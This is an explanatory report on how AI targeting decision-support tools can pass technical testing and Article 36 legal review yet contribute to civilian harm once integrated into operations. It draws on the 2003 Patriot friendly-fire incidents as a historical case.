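# AI targeting tools that pass tests and legal review but cause unexpected harm in military operations

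## Targeting tools, their tests and the law that governs their use

Armed forces use AI decision-support systems to help them decide what to attack. These systems analyse data, such as drone video, satellite images or intercepted calls, and recommend targets or actions to the people who take the formal decision. Before soldiers rely on such a tool, testers may measure how well it works and lawyers may check whether its use would be lawful, but both groups tend to look at one product at a time. In war, hurried staff use the tool alongside old databases and other programs, under a commander who wants more targets. This combination can kill civilians in ways that neither the testers nor the lawyers expected.

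Suppose an army buys a program that marks rocket launchers in drone images. It gets 94 of 100 images right in a trial, and the army installs it in an operations centre during an offensive. The program works about as well there as it did in the trial, but a second program copies each mark onto a shared map without the original image or the confidence score. The map also carries building records that nobody has updated for six years. An officer with four minutes per target finds a red symbol next to a compound that the records list as a depot, takes each as confirmation of the other, and approves a strike. The "launcher" is a truck loaded with irrigation pipes, and a family has been living in the depot for years.

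Bad data is partly at fault here, since current records would have shown a home. The fault also lies partly in integration, which is how a tool is joined to the data, other software, people, rules and tempo with which it is used. The map did not show the uncertainty, and the schedule left no time to look for it. Civilians also die for reasons that have little to do with data or integration, because a commander ignores the law or because a government has decided to accept more civilian deaths per strike. Better testing would do little to prevent those deaths. Outsiders often find it hard to tell which of these causes was at work.

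### The targeting process

The targeting process is the sequence from finding and checking a target to approving, striking and assessing it. Dorsey (2025), in *Proportionality under Pressure*, a policy note for an international commission on military AI, sets out the six phases of the version that military staffs call the joint targeting cycle. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, list the jobs that software can do along the way. Put together, the two accounts give roughly this picture:

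1. Commanders set the objectives of the campaign. Planners can use software to simulate courses of action.
2. Staff develop targets, which means finding candidates, verifying them and ranking them. Programs sort through imagery and signals intelligence and pick out patterns faster than analysts can. The invented launcher program belongs here.
3. Staff compare the available weapons. Programs calculate the likely effects of each weapon and estimate the harm to civilians nearby.
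4. The commander assigns aircraft, artillery or other forces to the target. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff, in a student guide to targeting, put the words "Commander's Decision" into the name of this phase. Software can help to allocate the forces.
5. Crews carry out the strike, still bound by the law and by their rules of engagement, the orders on when they may use force. Software can track the target for them.
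6. Staff assess the result and adjust later operations. Here too they can use software to process the incoming imagery and reports.

Dorsey finds that AI tools are used mainly in target development, capabilities analysis (the comparison of weapons) and mission execution. These phases do not run in strict order, and the results of each are used in the others. If a pipe truck is misidentified as a launcher during target development, the weapons software will correctly calculate the best way to destroy a launcher at that spot.

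Computers in targeting are not new. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-60* (2018), the US doctrine on joint targeting, already had an appendix on "Targeting Automation". Older tools mostly follow rules that a programmer wrote. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed and always returns the same answer for the same input. In machine learning, developers instead train a model on many examples, from which it derives its own procedure.

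The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) treats rule-based AI as "just software", which testers can assess by standard methods, reasoning from the parts to the whole. It warns that with learned models, a small change in the input can alter the output, and behaviour depends in complex ways on the training data. Both properties make it risky to generalise from any particular test.

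### Decision support and autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon applies force itself. Dorsey cites a working definition from UN talks in November 2024, under which such a system can identify or select a target, and engage it, without a human user intervening in those tasks. A decision-support system only makes a recommendation. The same image model could be used in either, so the two differ in what happens after the model produces its output. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives Pentagon testers separate guidance for machines that act with little or no operator involvement.

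Dorsey thinks people have underestimated decision-support tools because the human check makes them seem the safer of the two. If everyone assumes that a person will catch the software's mistakes, those mistakes start to seem unimportant. She points to recent conflicts in which such systems reportedly selected and even nominated targets. Nadibaidze and colleagues similarly object that the word "support" implies that the software strengthens human judgement, when it may weaken it. The definition of decision support only requires that a person formally decides. Experiments are needed to find out how often people accept a machine's output without enough checking, a tendency called automation bias.

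### The rules on attacks

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, binds the people who make these decisions. Its core rules on attacks are in *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (published by the International Committee of the Red Cross), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions.

The principle of distinction requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct operations only against combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and its destruction offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A building can therefore become a lawful target and later stop being one. When in doubt, the attacker must treat a person as a civilian and presume that a place that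 normally serves civilians, such as a house or a school, is not contributing to military action.

The rule of proportionality applies even when the target is a military objective. It prohibits an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. The treaty sets no numerical threshold for "excessive". Because the rule compares two forecasts, a program that estimates how many people are in a building can strongly affect the result.

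Planners must take precautions before and during an attack. They must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, and choose weapons and tactics to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must also give advance warning where circumstances permit, and cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military. In *Precautions in Attack*, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2005) conclude from state practice that the basic duty to take care and feasible precautions is also customary law, which binds states outside the treaty too. They find that this duty applies in civil wars as well as wars between states.

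How much checking Article 57, the article on precautions, requires depends largely on the meaning of "feasible". When Algeria joined the treaty, it declared that it interprets the word in light of the circumstances, information and means available at the time (the declaration is in the treaty database of WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency). The ICRC, in its summary of the rules, acknowledges that states still dispute which precautions are feasible, and lists the urgency of destroying the target among the factors that may count. On Algeria's reading, AI tools should raise the standard of checking, because they give planners access to more information. But the tools can also produce so many candidate targets that each gets only a few minutes, and Article 57 does not address whether attackers can justify a less thorough check by citing a pace they chose themselves.

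A program's confidence score also does not settle the legal question. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, argue against treating the certainty that an attacker needs as a single threshold. If they are right, no fixed confidence setting, whether 80 or 95 per cent, could replace a judgement about the particular attack. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (2025) identifies three parts of that judgement that depend on intelligence: whether the target is a military objective, whether the harm would be proportionate, and which precautions would be effective. A single false identification can cause errors in all three.

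These rules concern what planners could know and do before a strike. A strike that kills the wrong people may still be lawful if the planners did everything feasible with what they had, and a strike may be unlawful even if every program worked perfectly. Article 36 of the same treaty separately requires states to review whether new weapons are lawful before using them.

### What a test score measures

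Return to the launcher program and its trial. Of the 100 images, 20 showed a launcher and 80 did not.

| | Launcher in the image | No launcher in the image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program marks a launcher | 18 | 4 | 22 |
| Program marks nothing | 2 | 76 | 78 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Several different scores come out of this one table:

- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right: 18 plus 76 out of 100, or 94 per cent.
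- The false-positive rate is the share of non-targets that the program wrongly marks as targets: 4 out of 80, or 5 per cent.
- Precision is the share of marked items that really are targets: 18 out of 22, or about 82 per cent.
- Recall is the share of real targets that the program finds: 18 out of 20, or 90 per cent.
- The base rate is the share of real targets among everything the program examines: 20 out of 100, or 20 per cent. It describes the test set, and the program has no influence on it.

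An officer looking at a red symbol mostly needs to know the precision. In this trial nearly one mark in five was wrong, which the headline figure of 94 per cent does not show. In an extreme example of the same problem from the Department of Defense guidebook, a model that always predicts that terrorists are not about to attack would be 99.99999 per cent accurate but useless. The guidebook also explains that adjusting a model to find more of the real targets will generally produce more false alarms, and that the right balance depends on the mission. Precision also falls when real targets become rarer, even if the program treats launchers and trucks exactly as before.

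All these figures describe one set of images. Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to train or test a model and the data it processes in use. Suppose that 8 of the 80 images without a launcher showed pipe trucks, and that all 4 false alarms were among these 8. The program then mistakes half of all pipe trucks for launchers, but the trial contained so few that the false-positive rate was only 5 per cent. If the same software is used in a farming valley where half of the launcher-free images show pipe trucks, the rate rises to 25 per cent.

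The Pentagon's guidebook attributes this kind of decline, which engineers call drift, to a new mission, an enemy who adapts, or general changes in the world. Testers can detect drift by comparing recent inputs with the test data, but that may require recording equipment that no single mission needs, so someone has to request that equipment while engineers are still designing the system.

### Laboratory tests and operational tests

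The trial on 100 images was a laboratory test, in which testers gave the model examples whose answers they already knew and counted its mistakes. An operational test tries a system with its intended users under conditions meant to resemble real use. For the launcher program, the test would include real analysts, the shared map, the old building records and something like the four-minute limit.

US policy already requires much of this. Under the Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), operational testers may examine an AI model on its own, but they must evaluate it together with the other components, the people who work with it and the system as a whole. Where a system contains several models, they must consider the combined outcomes. They must also hold back a set of test data that the developers never receive, including examples unlike the training data, and assess whether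 users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour. The manual defines "emergent behavior" as unexpected patterns that arise when simple components of a complex AI system interact. For cybersecurity trials, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) extends the representative environment to other systems that exchange information with the one under test, as applicable.

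Under written US policy, then, testing covers more than the bare algorithm. Laboratory scores are still useful because they help engineers find which part failed. But CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, cautions that technical measures of a module or a system may not correlate directly with operational performance. The policy also has gaps. The 2024 manual does not yet cover generative AI, which writes text or makes images, or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. The Pentagon's guidebook, published a few months later, noted that there were no published procedures for formally validating and accrediting machine-learning models, although department rules required both.

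Even a well-run operational test covers only the conditions its planners choose. They decide which databases, units and rules of engagement belong to the "system", and how many targets an hour are realistic. If the planners of the launcher trial had expected 20 targets a day and the offensive required 200, they could have run the test honestly and still failed to test the tool at the rate it would be used.

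### Three senses of "in isolation"

Critics often object that armies assess targeting tools "in isolation". The phrase can refer to three different problems, and fixing one may not fix the others.

A test can cover one component without the others. The launcher program and the map can each pass separately without anyone examining what happens when the map leaves out the confidence score. An operational test with the real map and real users could catch this.

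An assessment can cover one strike without the rest of the campaign. A commander might approve 300 strikes, each with two expected civilian deaths, and find each proportionate, without any decision-maker seeing the expected total of 600. A systematic error is also hard to see in a single strike. One mistaken strike on a truck carrying pipes looks like bad luck, and only someone who compares many strikes will notice that the program keeps marking such trucks as targets. Testing the complete system before deployment would not help much, because the pattern arises from how the army uses it over weeks.

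A tool's approval may also reflect only the conditions when it was given. For example, a tool might be approved in spring. By autumn, the developers may have retrained the model, the building records will be older, the enemy may have learned to hide launchers under tarpaulins, and headquarters may have shortened the check from ten minutes to four. The Department of Defense manual addresses such changes through plans to monitor a system after fielding and detect drift in its data promptly. Monitoring only the model's inputs might detect the tarpaulins, but it would miss the order that shortened the check.

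## What a legal review of a weapon examines and what it leaves out

Lawyers, like testers, can approve a tool under conditions that later change. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a legal review of every new "weapon, means or method of warfare", but the drafters did not define any of these terms. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) traces much of the disagreement about Article 36 to the missing definitions.

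### The duty in Article 36

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires each state party to determine whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon, means or method of warfare "in some or all circumstances". The review covers the Protocol and every other rule of international law that binds the state, so reviewers of a mass surveillance program may also have to consider the right to privacy. More than 170 states are parties to the Protocol, but Buchan quotes a 2019 estimate that fewer than 20 countries are known to conduct reviews, and he concludes that many parties are probably not meeting the obligation.

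The duty to review a new weapon applies in peacetime too. It begins when a state studies the weapon and continues while the state develops, acquires or adopts it. Buchan thinks a light review is enough at the study stage. A state that buys a finished product must do its own review and cannot rely on the seller's assurances or another government's approval. If a police force has been developing a surveillance program, the state must review it once it decides that the program has a military use.

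The treaty does not specify who should conduct the review. A standing committee, a single official, or even a commander with a legal adviser can do it. Buchan doubts that a commander in the field could review a complex AI system, because the commander may lack the technical knowledge and have no engineers to ask.

Reviewers judge the normal or expected use of a weapon. Lawand (2006), in *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods*, which the ICRC published to help states set up reviews, explains that they need not foresee every misuse, since almost any weapon can be misused. But she also says they must assess a weapon together with the way forces will use it, including the tactics, rules of engagement and operating procedures. In principle, then, Article 36 lets lawyers look beyond the product itself. The reviewers of the launcher program from the earlier example could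 ask about the shared map, the old building records and the four minutes per target. Whether they do depends largely on how much the army has decided, and told them, by the time they write their opinion.

### The United States, Israel and customary law

Neither the United States nor Israel has joined Additional Protocol I. The United States set up a formal review procedure in 1974, three years before states adopted the Protocol. The Department of Defense requires reviews as a matter of policy, and the US government says it "does not regard Article 36 as reflecting customary law". According to Buchan, US reviews cover only weapons and weapon systems, not means or methods of warfare more generally. This narrower scope could exclude software that recommends targets.

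Israel told a UN meeting of experts in April 2016 that Article 36 does not bind it, but that legal reviews are the best way for a state to make sure it uses only lawful means of warfare. Buchan names Israel and the United States as the only states outside the Protocol that are known to conduct reviews. In the statement he quotes, Israel recommends reviews without describing a procedure, and published accounts differ on whether it has a regular one.

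A customary rule could bind the United States and Israel even though neither has joined the treaty. Supporters of such a rule can cite the treaty's many parties and the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, in which states agreed to consider the legality of future weapons. Buchan sees two difficulties. Many parties do not seem to comply, and when nearly every state has joined a treaty, the conduct of the few that have not carries particular weight. The United States rejects the customary rule, and Israel has stopped short of endorsing it.

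Another argument relies on the duty in the Geneva Conventions to "respect and to ensure respect" for humanitarian law. The ICRC holds that a state cannot fulfil this duty without reviewing its new weapons. Buchan partly agrees, arguing that states must check a weapon against humanitarian law before they field it, but that this duty is narrower than Article 36, which starts at the study stage and covers all of international law. Assaad and Dorsey (2025), in *Designing Lawful Military AI*, consider Article 36 itself arguably customary. Few states conduct reviews at all, so the evidence for a customary rule identical to Article 36 looks thin, and the narrower duty is easier to defend.

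### The steps of a review

Article 36 prescribes no procedure. Lawand and Buchan describe much the same sequence:

1. Reviewers decide whether the item is a new weapon, means or method of warfare. If it is not, the review ends there.
2. They gather the facts, including a technical description, data on performance, and effects on health and the environment. For an AI system they also need to understand how developers trained it and how it did in tests.
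3. They look for a specific ban. Treaties and customary law prohibit poison, chemical and biological weapons, and lasers designed to blind, among other things.
4. If they find no specific ban, they apply the general rules. These prohibit weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, for example, and weapons that nobody can direct at a specific military objective.
5. They approve the weapon, reject it, or approve it with conditions.

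When no treaty or customary rule covers a case, Lawand adds a step in which reviewers consider the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience. These phrases come from the Martens Clause, which appears in several treaties on the law of war. Buchan disagrees that the clause is a separate standard and would use it only to interpret the other rules.

Legal reviewers get most of their technical evidence from tests run by other people. Article 36 requires a legal assessment, so reviewers do not have to be engineers, but Buchan thinks they need to understand the test results well and stay in close contact with the people who produced them. Any weakness in the testing therefore weakens the legal opinion too. For example, a lawyer who is told only the launcher program's accuracy will not learn its precision.

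Good test results may not be enough either. Buchan points out that developers often cannot explain why a neural network produces its outputs, so a good record of telling combatants from civilians "may be more luck than judgement". The training data may be incomplete or artificial. An enemy can also disguise objects, for instance by altering a school bus so that the software mistakes it for a military vehicle. Buchan argues that technical experts have to satisfy the reviewers on these points. If they cannot, the reviewers may have to restrict the system to predictable environments or require direct human control, and they may have to refuse approval if such limits would not work.

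Target-recommendation software easily passes the check against specific bans, because none of the treaties that Lawand lists concerns it. States are still considering whether to write a treaty on autonomous weapons.

The general rules are harder to apply in a review because, as Lawand explains, commanders usually apply rules such as proportionality in the field, case by case. Before a weapon has been used, reviewers can only judge whether forces will be capable of using it lawfully in certain foreseeable situations. A bomb with a very wide blast might pass that test for use in a desert but not in a city. The launcher program would probably pass, since an officer could use it lawfully by checking every mark against a recent image.

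Much of a review's practical value therefore lies in the conditions it sets. Lawand recommends that reviewers attach these to the approval and that the armed forces write them into the rules of engagement or operating procedures. Buchan gives the example of an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that distinguishes combatants from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewers could give commanders a checklist that limits the vehicle to the conditions in which it works. He also discusses Where's Daddy?, an Israeli program that tracks people to their homes so that the army can strike them there. He argues that reviewers would have to warn commanders of the risk of excessive civilian deaths and require a careful estimate of harm before each attack, and that they should also tell commanders to consider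 waiting until fewer civilians are present.

For the launcher program, a useful condition might be that officers must open the original image before approving any strike. This would compensate for the missing confidence scores quite well if the officers had time to comply.

### Whether decision-support software needs a review at all

Lawyers can attach conditions to software only if it is submitted to them for review. Most authorities agree that a weapon is an instrument for carrying out attacks, which the Protocol defines as acts of violence. Recommending a target is not itself an act of violence, but a program that does so may still belong to a weapon system if it is an integral part of one. The Netherlands and Switzerland have given the example of a targeting sensor installed in a missile system, which reviewers must consider along with the missile. Buchan would treat Israel's Iron Dome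 air defence as a single weapon system, because nothing interrupts the chain from detecting a rocket to intercepting it. With decision-support software, a person interrupts that chain, so the argument is mostly about the words "means" and "method".

Buchan uses a common definition of means of warfare, which covers equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's offensive capability. He concludes that Lavender and Gospel, two Israeli programs that recommend people and buildings as targets, are means of warfare even though people make the final decision. Programs that map terrain or help aircraft navigate are not. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) report in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that the ICRC also favours review. The ICRC classes software built into a weapon platform as a means of warfare, and software that influences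 how forces use their weapons as a method of warfare.

Klonowska (2020), in the yearbook chapter *Article 36*, proposes that an item needs review if it meets all four of these criteria: it poses a challenge to the application of humanitarian law, is integral to military decision-making, significantly affects operations, and contributes to critical offensive capabilities.

The narrow reading excludes these programs, and official US definitions support it. A 1979 Army regulation limits a weapon system to the weapon and those components that have "a direct injuring or damaging effect" on people or property. A program that displays a red symbol on a map does not directly injure anyone. A Defense Department working group later proposed a definition that mentions emerging technologies but keeps essentially the same limit.

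There are also practical arguments for drawing the line there. Radios, weather forecasts and spreadsheets all affect whom an army attacks, and a small legal office that had to review them all would have less time for weapons. The law also already regulates the decision to attack. Article 57 requires commanders to verify targets, and Article 82 requires states to make legal advisers available to them. If commanders and advisers do their jobs properly, a separate review of the software might add little.

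Overload is a reasonable worry, but Klonowska's criteria would exclude most office equipment. Buchan's boundary is less clear because he excludes terrain maps but relies on a test that covers any surveillance system whose information is used in targeting. The building records that contributed to a family's deaths in the launcher example are map data.

*AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) takes up Dorsey's objection to relying on the human check. Drawing on reports from Gaza, it argues that these systems can leave people with little or no real part in decisions that matter legally. It focuses mainly on the duty to take precautions, but this argument also weakens the narrow reading of Article 36, which depends on the person being an effective check.

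The United States is not a party to the treaty, so its definitions cannot settle what the treaty means for the states that are. Some of those states define weapons more broadly. An Australian instruction of 2005 includes "targeting devices", and a Norwegian directive of 2003 covers any means of warfare particularly suited for use in combat. The broad reading seems better for programs that nominate targets. But Blanchard and Bruun find that states have not yet addressed the question systematically, so a government could make a respectable argument for leaving such a program unreviewed.

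Governments have some experience reviewing software. Vestner and Borgesano (2025), in *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, suggest borrowing from reviews of cyber weapons, where lawyers have already had to decide which programs need review and when a changing program needs to be reviewed again.

### The tool without its connections

A state that reviews its targeting software can still miss harm that arises from how the army connects and uses it. Article 36 applies to "a new weapon, means or method of warfare", in the singular. When an army links two approved programs, it may regard neither as new. Buchan would require another review if the change is material, and a link that removes every confidence score surely should count. But somebody has to notice and report the change, and the team that maintains the map may see the link as a routine data feed.

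The risk can also depend on what a decision-support system is connected to. Blanchard and Bruun compare a standalone system with one connected to a weapons platform. In some experimental programmes, the software feeds a live fire-control system and can automatically cue a weapon for the human user. This leaves fewer steps at which someone might question a recommendation before it leads to an attack. Blanchard and Bruun also note that it is unclear how far Article 36 covers critical software that is only one component of a larger decision-support system.

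A careful reviewer could examine many of these links, because they are part of the expected use. Buchan says a buyer must conduct its own review partly because it may combine the product with equipment the manufacturer never considered. But an army may add links after the purchase, when the legal review is already finished.

### Volume and speed

Commanders decide the number of targets per day, and a description of the software does not include it. If officers have 800 minutes a day to check the launcher program's marks, they can spend 40 minutes on each of 20 marks, but only four minutes on each of 200. If the model were the same in both cases and the images contained the same mix of launchers and trucks as in the trial, three or four of the 20 marks would be wrong, compared with about 36 of the 200.

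According to Blanchard and Bruun, higher speed means that forces can carry out more attacks in quick succession and can attack before better information arrives, for example about civilians in a building. In an interview published by the University of Amsterdam (2026), Klonowska observes that people who operate at high speed have no time in practice for extra precautions. Yet the law requires precautions only where they are feasible.

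Reviewers could attach a limit, such as a minimum checking time or a maximum number of recommendations per officer. Such a limit would be lawful and fairly simple to write, but it would slow targeting, and armies buy these tools largely for speed. Article 36 does not require a state to predict an emergency order that raises the rate tenfold. But if the army has planned for 200 targets a day from the start, that rate is the expected use, and a review based on 20 a day would be inadequate by Lawand's standard.

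### Changes after approval

Klonowska's doctoral thesis, *Techno-Legal Tinkering in War* (2026), draws on interviews with military practitioners and describes how armies keep modifying, retraining and fine-tuning AI models, which she calls tinkering. In the Amsterdam interview, she says engineers work alongside commanders and constantly update the interface, data and models. She considers these updates necessary to meet the military's needs, but also a problem, because a small change to the code can have large consequences and armies usually cannot test the updated system adequately.

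Article 36 covers some modifications. Lawand applies it to existing weapons that a state modifies in a way that alters their function, and to weapons modified after they have passed a review. Buchan thinks a new review is needed only for a material change, such as turning a program that defends a state's own networks into one that pursues attackers on their networks. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not need one. He rejects the suggestion that states must review AI systems continuously throughout their service. Assaad and Dorsey think a single review before deployment is no longer enough for machine-learning models, which can change after deployment.

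The two positions are closer than they look, because a model that is not retrained and does not learn in use may not need another review. The difficulty with Buchan's test is recognising a material change in a model. Engineers might, for example, adjust the launcher program to miss fewer launchers. If it then found 19 of the 20 launchers in the trial images instead of 18, but raised 10 false alarms instead of 4, its precision would fall from about 82 per cent to 66 per cent. Its function would be the same, and its users might welcome the update. Reviewers who think of material change as a new function could overlook this update, as well as a series of smaller ones with the same total effect.

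### New uses

Users also change what a system is for. Assaad and Dorsey call this "intention creep" and give the example of Project Maven, which began as a video analysis tool but was later used by operators for targeting. In the Amsterdam interview, Klonowska reports that militaries use many AI tools for tasks the tools were not specifically designed to do.

Because reviewers assess a tool for its expected use, they can easily miss a later change in how it is used. If analysts are supposed to use a program to sort old footage, its reviewers have no reason to examine how well it would choose targets an hour before a strike. An error rate that is acceptable for sorting footage, where a mistake wastes an analyst's time, could be unacceptable for targeting.

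The law on this point is reasonably good on paper. Assaad and Dorsey argue that a new function should trigger a fresh review, and British policy already requires one after any change in a system's use or capability. Such a policy works only if the people who discover a new use tell the lawyers. An analyst who finds a convenient function during an operation may not think of it as introducing a new means of warfare.

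### Whether Lavender and Gospel could pass

Assaad and Dorsey believe that programs like Lavender and Gospel might well meet the formal requirements of an Article 36 review. This is their judgement about the legal criteria, and they do not report an actual review. They attribute the problem less to the programs' design or initial assessment than to how the Israeli army used them in targeting, where the volume of output made it harder to comply with the law.

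The claim is plausible, because no treaty specifically bans such programs and reviewers might well find that an army could use them lawfully in some circumstances. Such a finding would not show that the programs were accurate. Assaad and Dorsey themselves refer to reports of technical inaccuracies in the systems used in Gaza, and they warn that some military AI developed without proper engineering practice may not be legally compliant. A program that makes many errors could still pass, because Article 36 sets no maximum error rate and reviewers can respond to errors by attaching conditions.

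A defender of the existing law could argue that it is working as intended. A review bars weapons that nobody could use lawfully and restricts some others, and commanders then judge each attack. A rifle passes review even though a soldier can shoot a civilian with it, and nobody thinks the reviewers made a mistake. If officers approved recommendations without doing everything feasible to verify them, they breached their duties under Article 57, and the remedy is to enforce those duties.

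This reply is right about responsibility, and Assaad and Dorsey also insist that commanders cannot hand theirs over to technology. But the comparison with a rifle is weak, because targeting software supplies some of the facts on which the commander's legal judgement depends, such as who is a civilian, and a rifle does not. Blanchard and Bruun warn that speed and automation bias can lead the person to approve the software's recommendations passively. If the reviewers approve the software because a commander will check its output, and the commander trusts the output because the software has been approved, then neither has properly examined it. The conditions that Buchan recommends would help, because commanders would learn from them where the software is likely to fail. Approval without those conditions could do some harm by making the software look safer than it is.

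No legal review of the Israeli programs Lavender and Gospel or the American targeting platform Maven Smart System appears to be public, so outsiders cannot easily tell what the reviewers did. Buchan notes that states tend to conduct reviews in secret and classify the results, although some, including Australia, have published guidance on their procedures. His discussion of the Israeli programs relies on outside accounts, mainly from journalists and a human rights organisation.

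The idea that these tools were "lawful in isolation" is therefore an assumption. Lawyers may have approved them outright, or approved them with limits that units later ignored. Or no lawyer may have reviewed them under these rules, because officials decided that software that only recommends targets is not a weapon. The Maven Smart System could fall outside the US definition of a weapon for this reason. If the tools were never reviewed, the harm they caused would be better evidence of which tools governments exempt from legal review than of the quality of those reviews.

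## Patriot air defence in Iraq, 2003

Governments keep most legal reviews of targeting software secret, but British and American investigators published findings about an older automated system, the US Army's Patriot air defence missile. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft, killing three aircrew, and an American fighter attacked a Patriot battery. Unlike the decision-support systems described so far, Patriot used rules written by engineers instead of machine learning, and in one mode it could launch missiles without human approval. The people killed were also coalition aircrew rather than civilians.

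Patriot did its main job well. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot units engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. It judged eight of these engagements successful and the ninth probably successful.

### How Patriot classified objects and what crews could override

A Patriot radar follows objects in the sky, and each appears to the crew as a "track". The computer compares the track's speed, height and path with stored criteria and classifies it, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. It also uses identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio signal that prompts an aircraft to send a coded reply. Without a reply, the track is more likely to be classified as hostile.

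*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), by an Army psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, describes how much control crews had over firing. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Operators can also abort a missile in flight. Apart from these interventions, automatic mode gave crews few points at which they could influence the computer's decisions.

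Engineers had adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where the sky is more crowded and tracks are easier to confuse, and when the Army fielded it in 1984, crews had guidance not to use automatic mode. But ballistic missiles are too fast for people to handle each step, so crews switched it on against Iraqi Scuds in 1991. Hawley recalls reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in that war. The Army still came out of the war very confident in the automatic mode, and in 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against relying on it.

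### The Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado at 17,938 feet as the aircraft descended towards its base in Kuwait. Both crew members died instantly. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry, which had access to the wreckage, the aircraft's data recorder and statements from British and American witnesses.

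The Patriot crew were watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They interrogated the track by IFF and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, as their rules of engagement allowed. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado's path changed. FlightGlobal reports that the crew were monitoring up to 50 tracks and that the unit had engaged a real Iraqi missile the day before. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), the US military's account of its investigation, says Central Command also concluded that the crew had followed the rules and found no negligence.

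### The F-16

On 24 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile that damaged the radar but hurt nobody, according to Fox News' *F-16 fires on Patriot missile battery*. The Defense Science Board says the battery was believed to be an enemy one, so this time the Patriot was misidentified.

Several other allied crews had to manoeuvre hard and call for help to break a Patriot radar's lock, according to a history of the air campaign quoted in Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*.

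### The F/A-18

On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. UPI (2003) reports that he had named Patriots among his main concerns in his last email home.

Published accounts of White's death differ. Hawley writes that after the Tornado was lost, units put their launchers on standby so that commanders could check again before anything fired. The system then reported a false ballistic missile track, which was later blamed on electromagnetic interference. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker searched for the reported missile and found White's jet instead.

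According to Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told the command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later, a second battery did too. The reports reinforced one another, and the command centre ordered two missiles launched. This account does not describe a phantom track. NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the summary also says soldiers violated launch procedures but does not explain why the batteries misidentified the jet.

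Hawley's version explains more, and he took part in the Army Research Laboratory's assessment of the shoot-downs. But he gave it years later, and his earlier article *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011) says simply that the system misclassified the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to establish exact causes. If Central Command is right, the operators made much the same error as the officer in the launcher example, who treated a red symbol and an old record as independent evidence.

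According to an Army presentation, a battery in Jordan had seen false missile tracks before the invasion, and this information was not shared. John Pike of the think tank Global Security found the presentation on an Army website, and CBS-11, an American television station, reported on it. The Register (2004) retells a reporter's account of a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, bursting into a command post and shouting "Don't shoot!"

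### Four causes

The British inquiry found that Patriot's criteria for classifying targets as anti-radiation missiles covered the many types available worldwide, and a Tornado descending to land met them. It thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. The Defense Science Board made a related criticism of Patriot's operating philosophy, which was largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks. In 30 days of war, however, Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

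Friendly aircraft could not reliably identify themselves. The Board found that Mode 4, the encrypted form of IFF, "performed very poorly". The Tornado's IFF had passed a ground check but had a fault, most likely in its power supply, that the cockpit instruments may not have shown. The crew could use the procedure for flying without IFF only if they knew that theirs had failed. The battery had also not loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted form that all coalition aircraft used. The Board counted the missing codes as a contributory factor, although loading them would not have helped if a power failure had silenced both modes.

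The battery was also cut off from the wider air picture because its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. It reached its headquarters through a radio relay with a neighbouring battery. The inquiry thought this might be one reason the battery lacked the Mode 1 codes, and that a crew with a better view of the airspace would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly. The Board also found that Patriot, the Navy's Aegis system and airborne radar planes could not reliably match one another's tracks.

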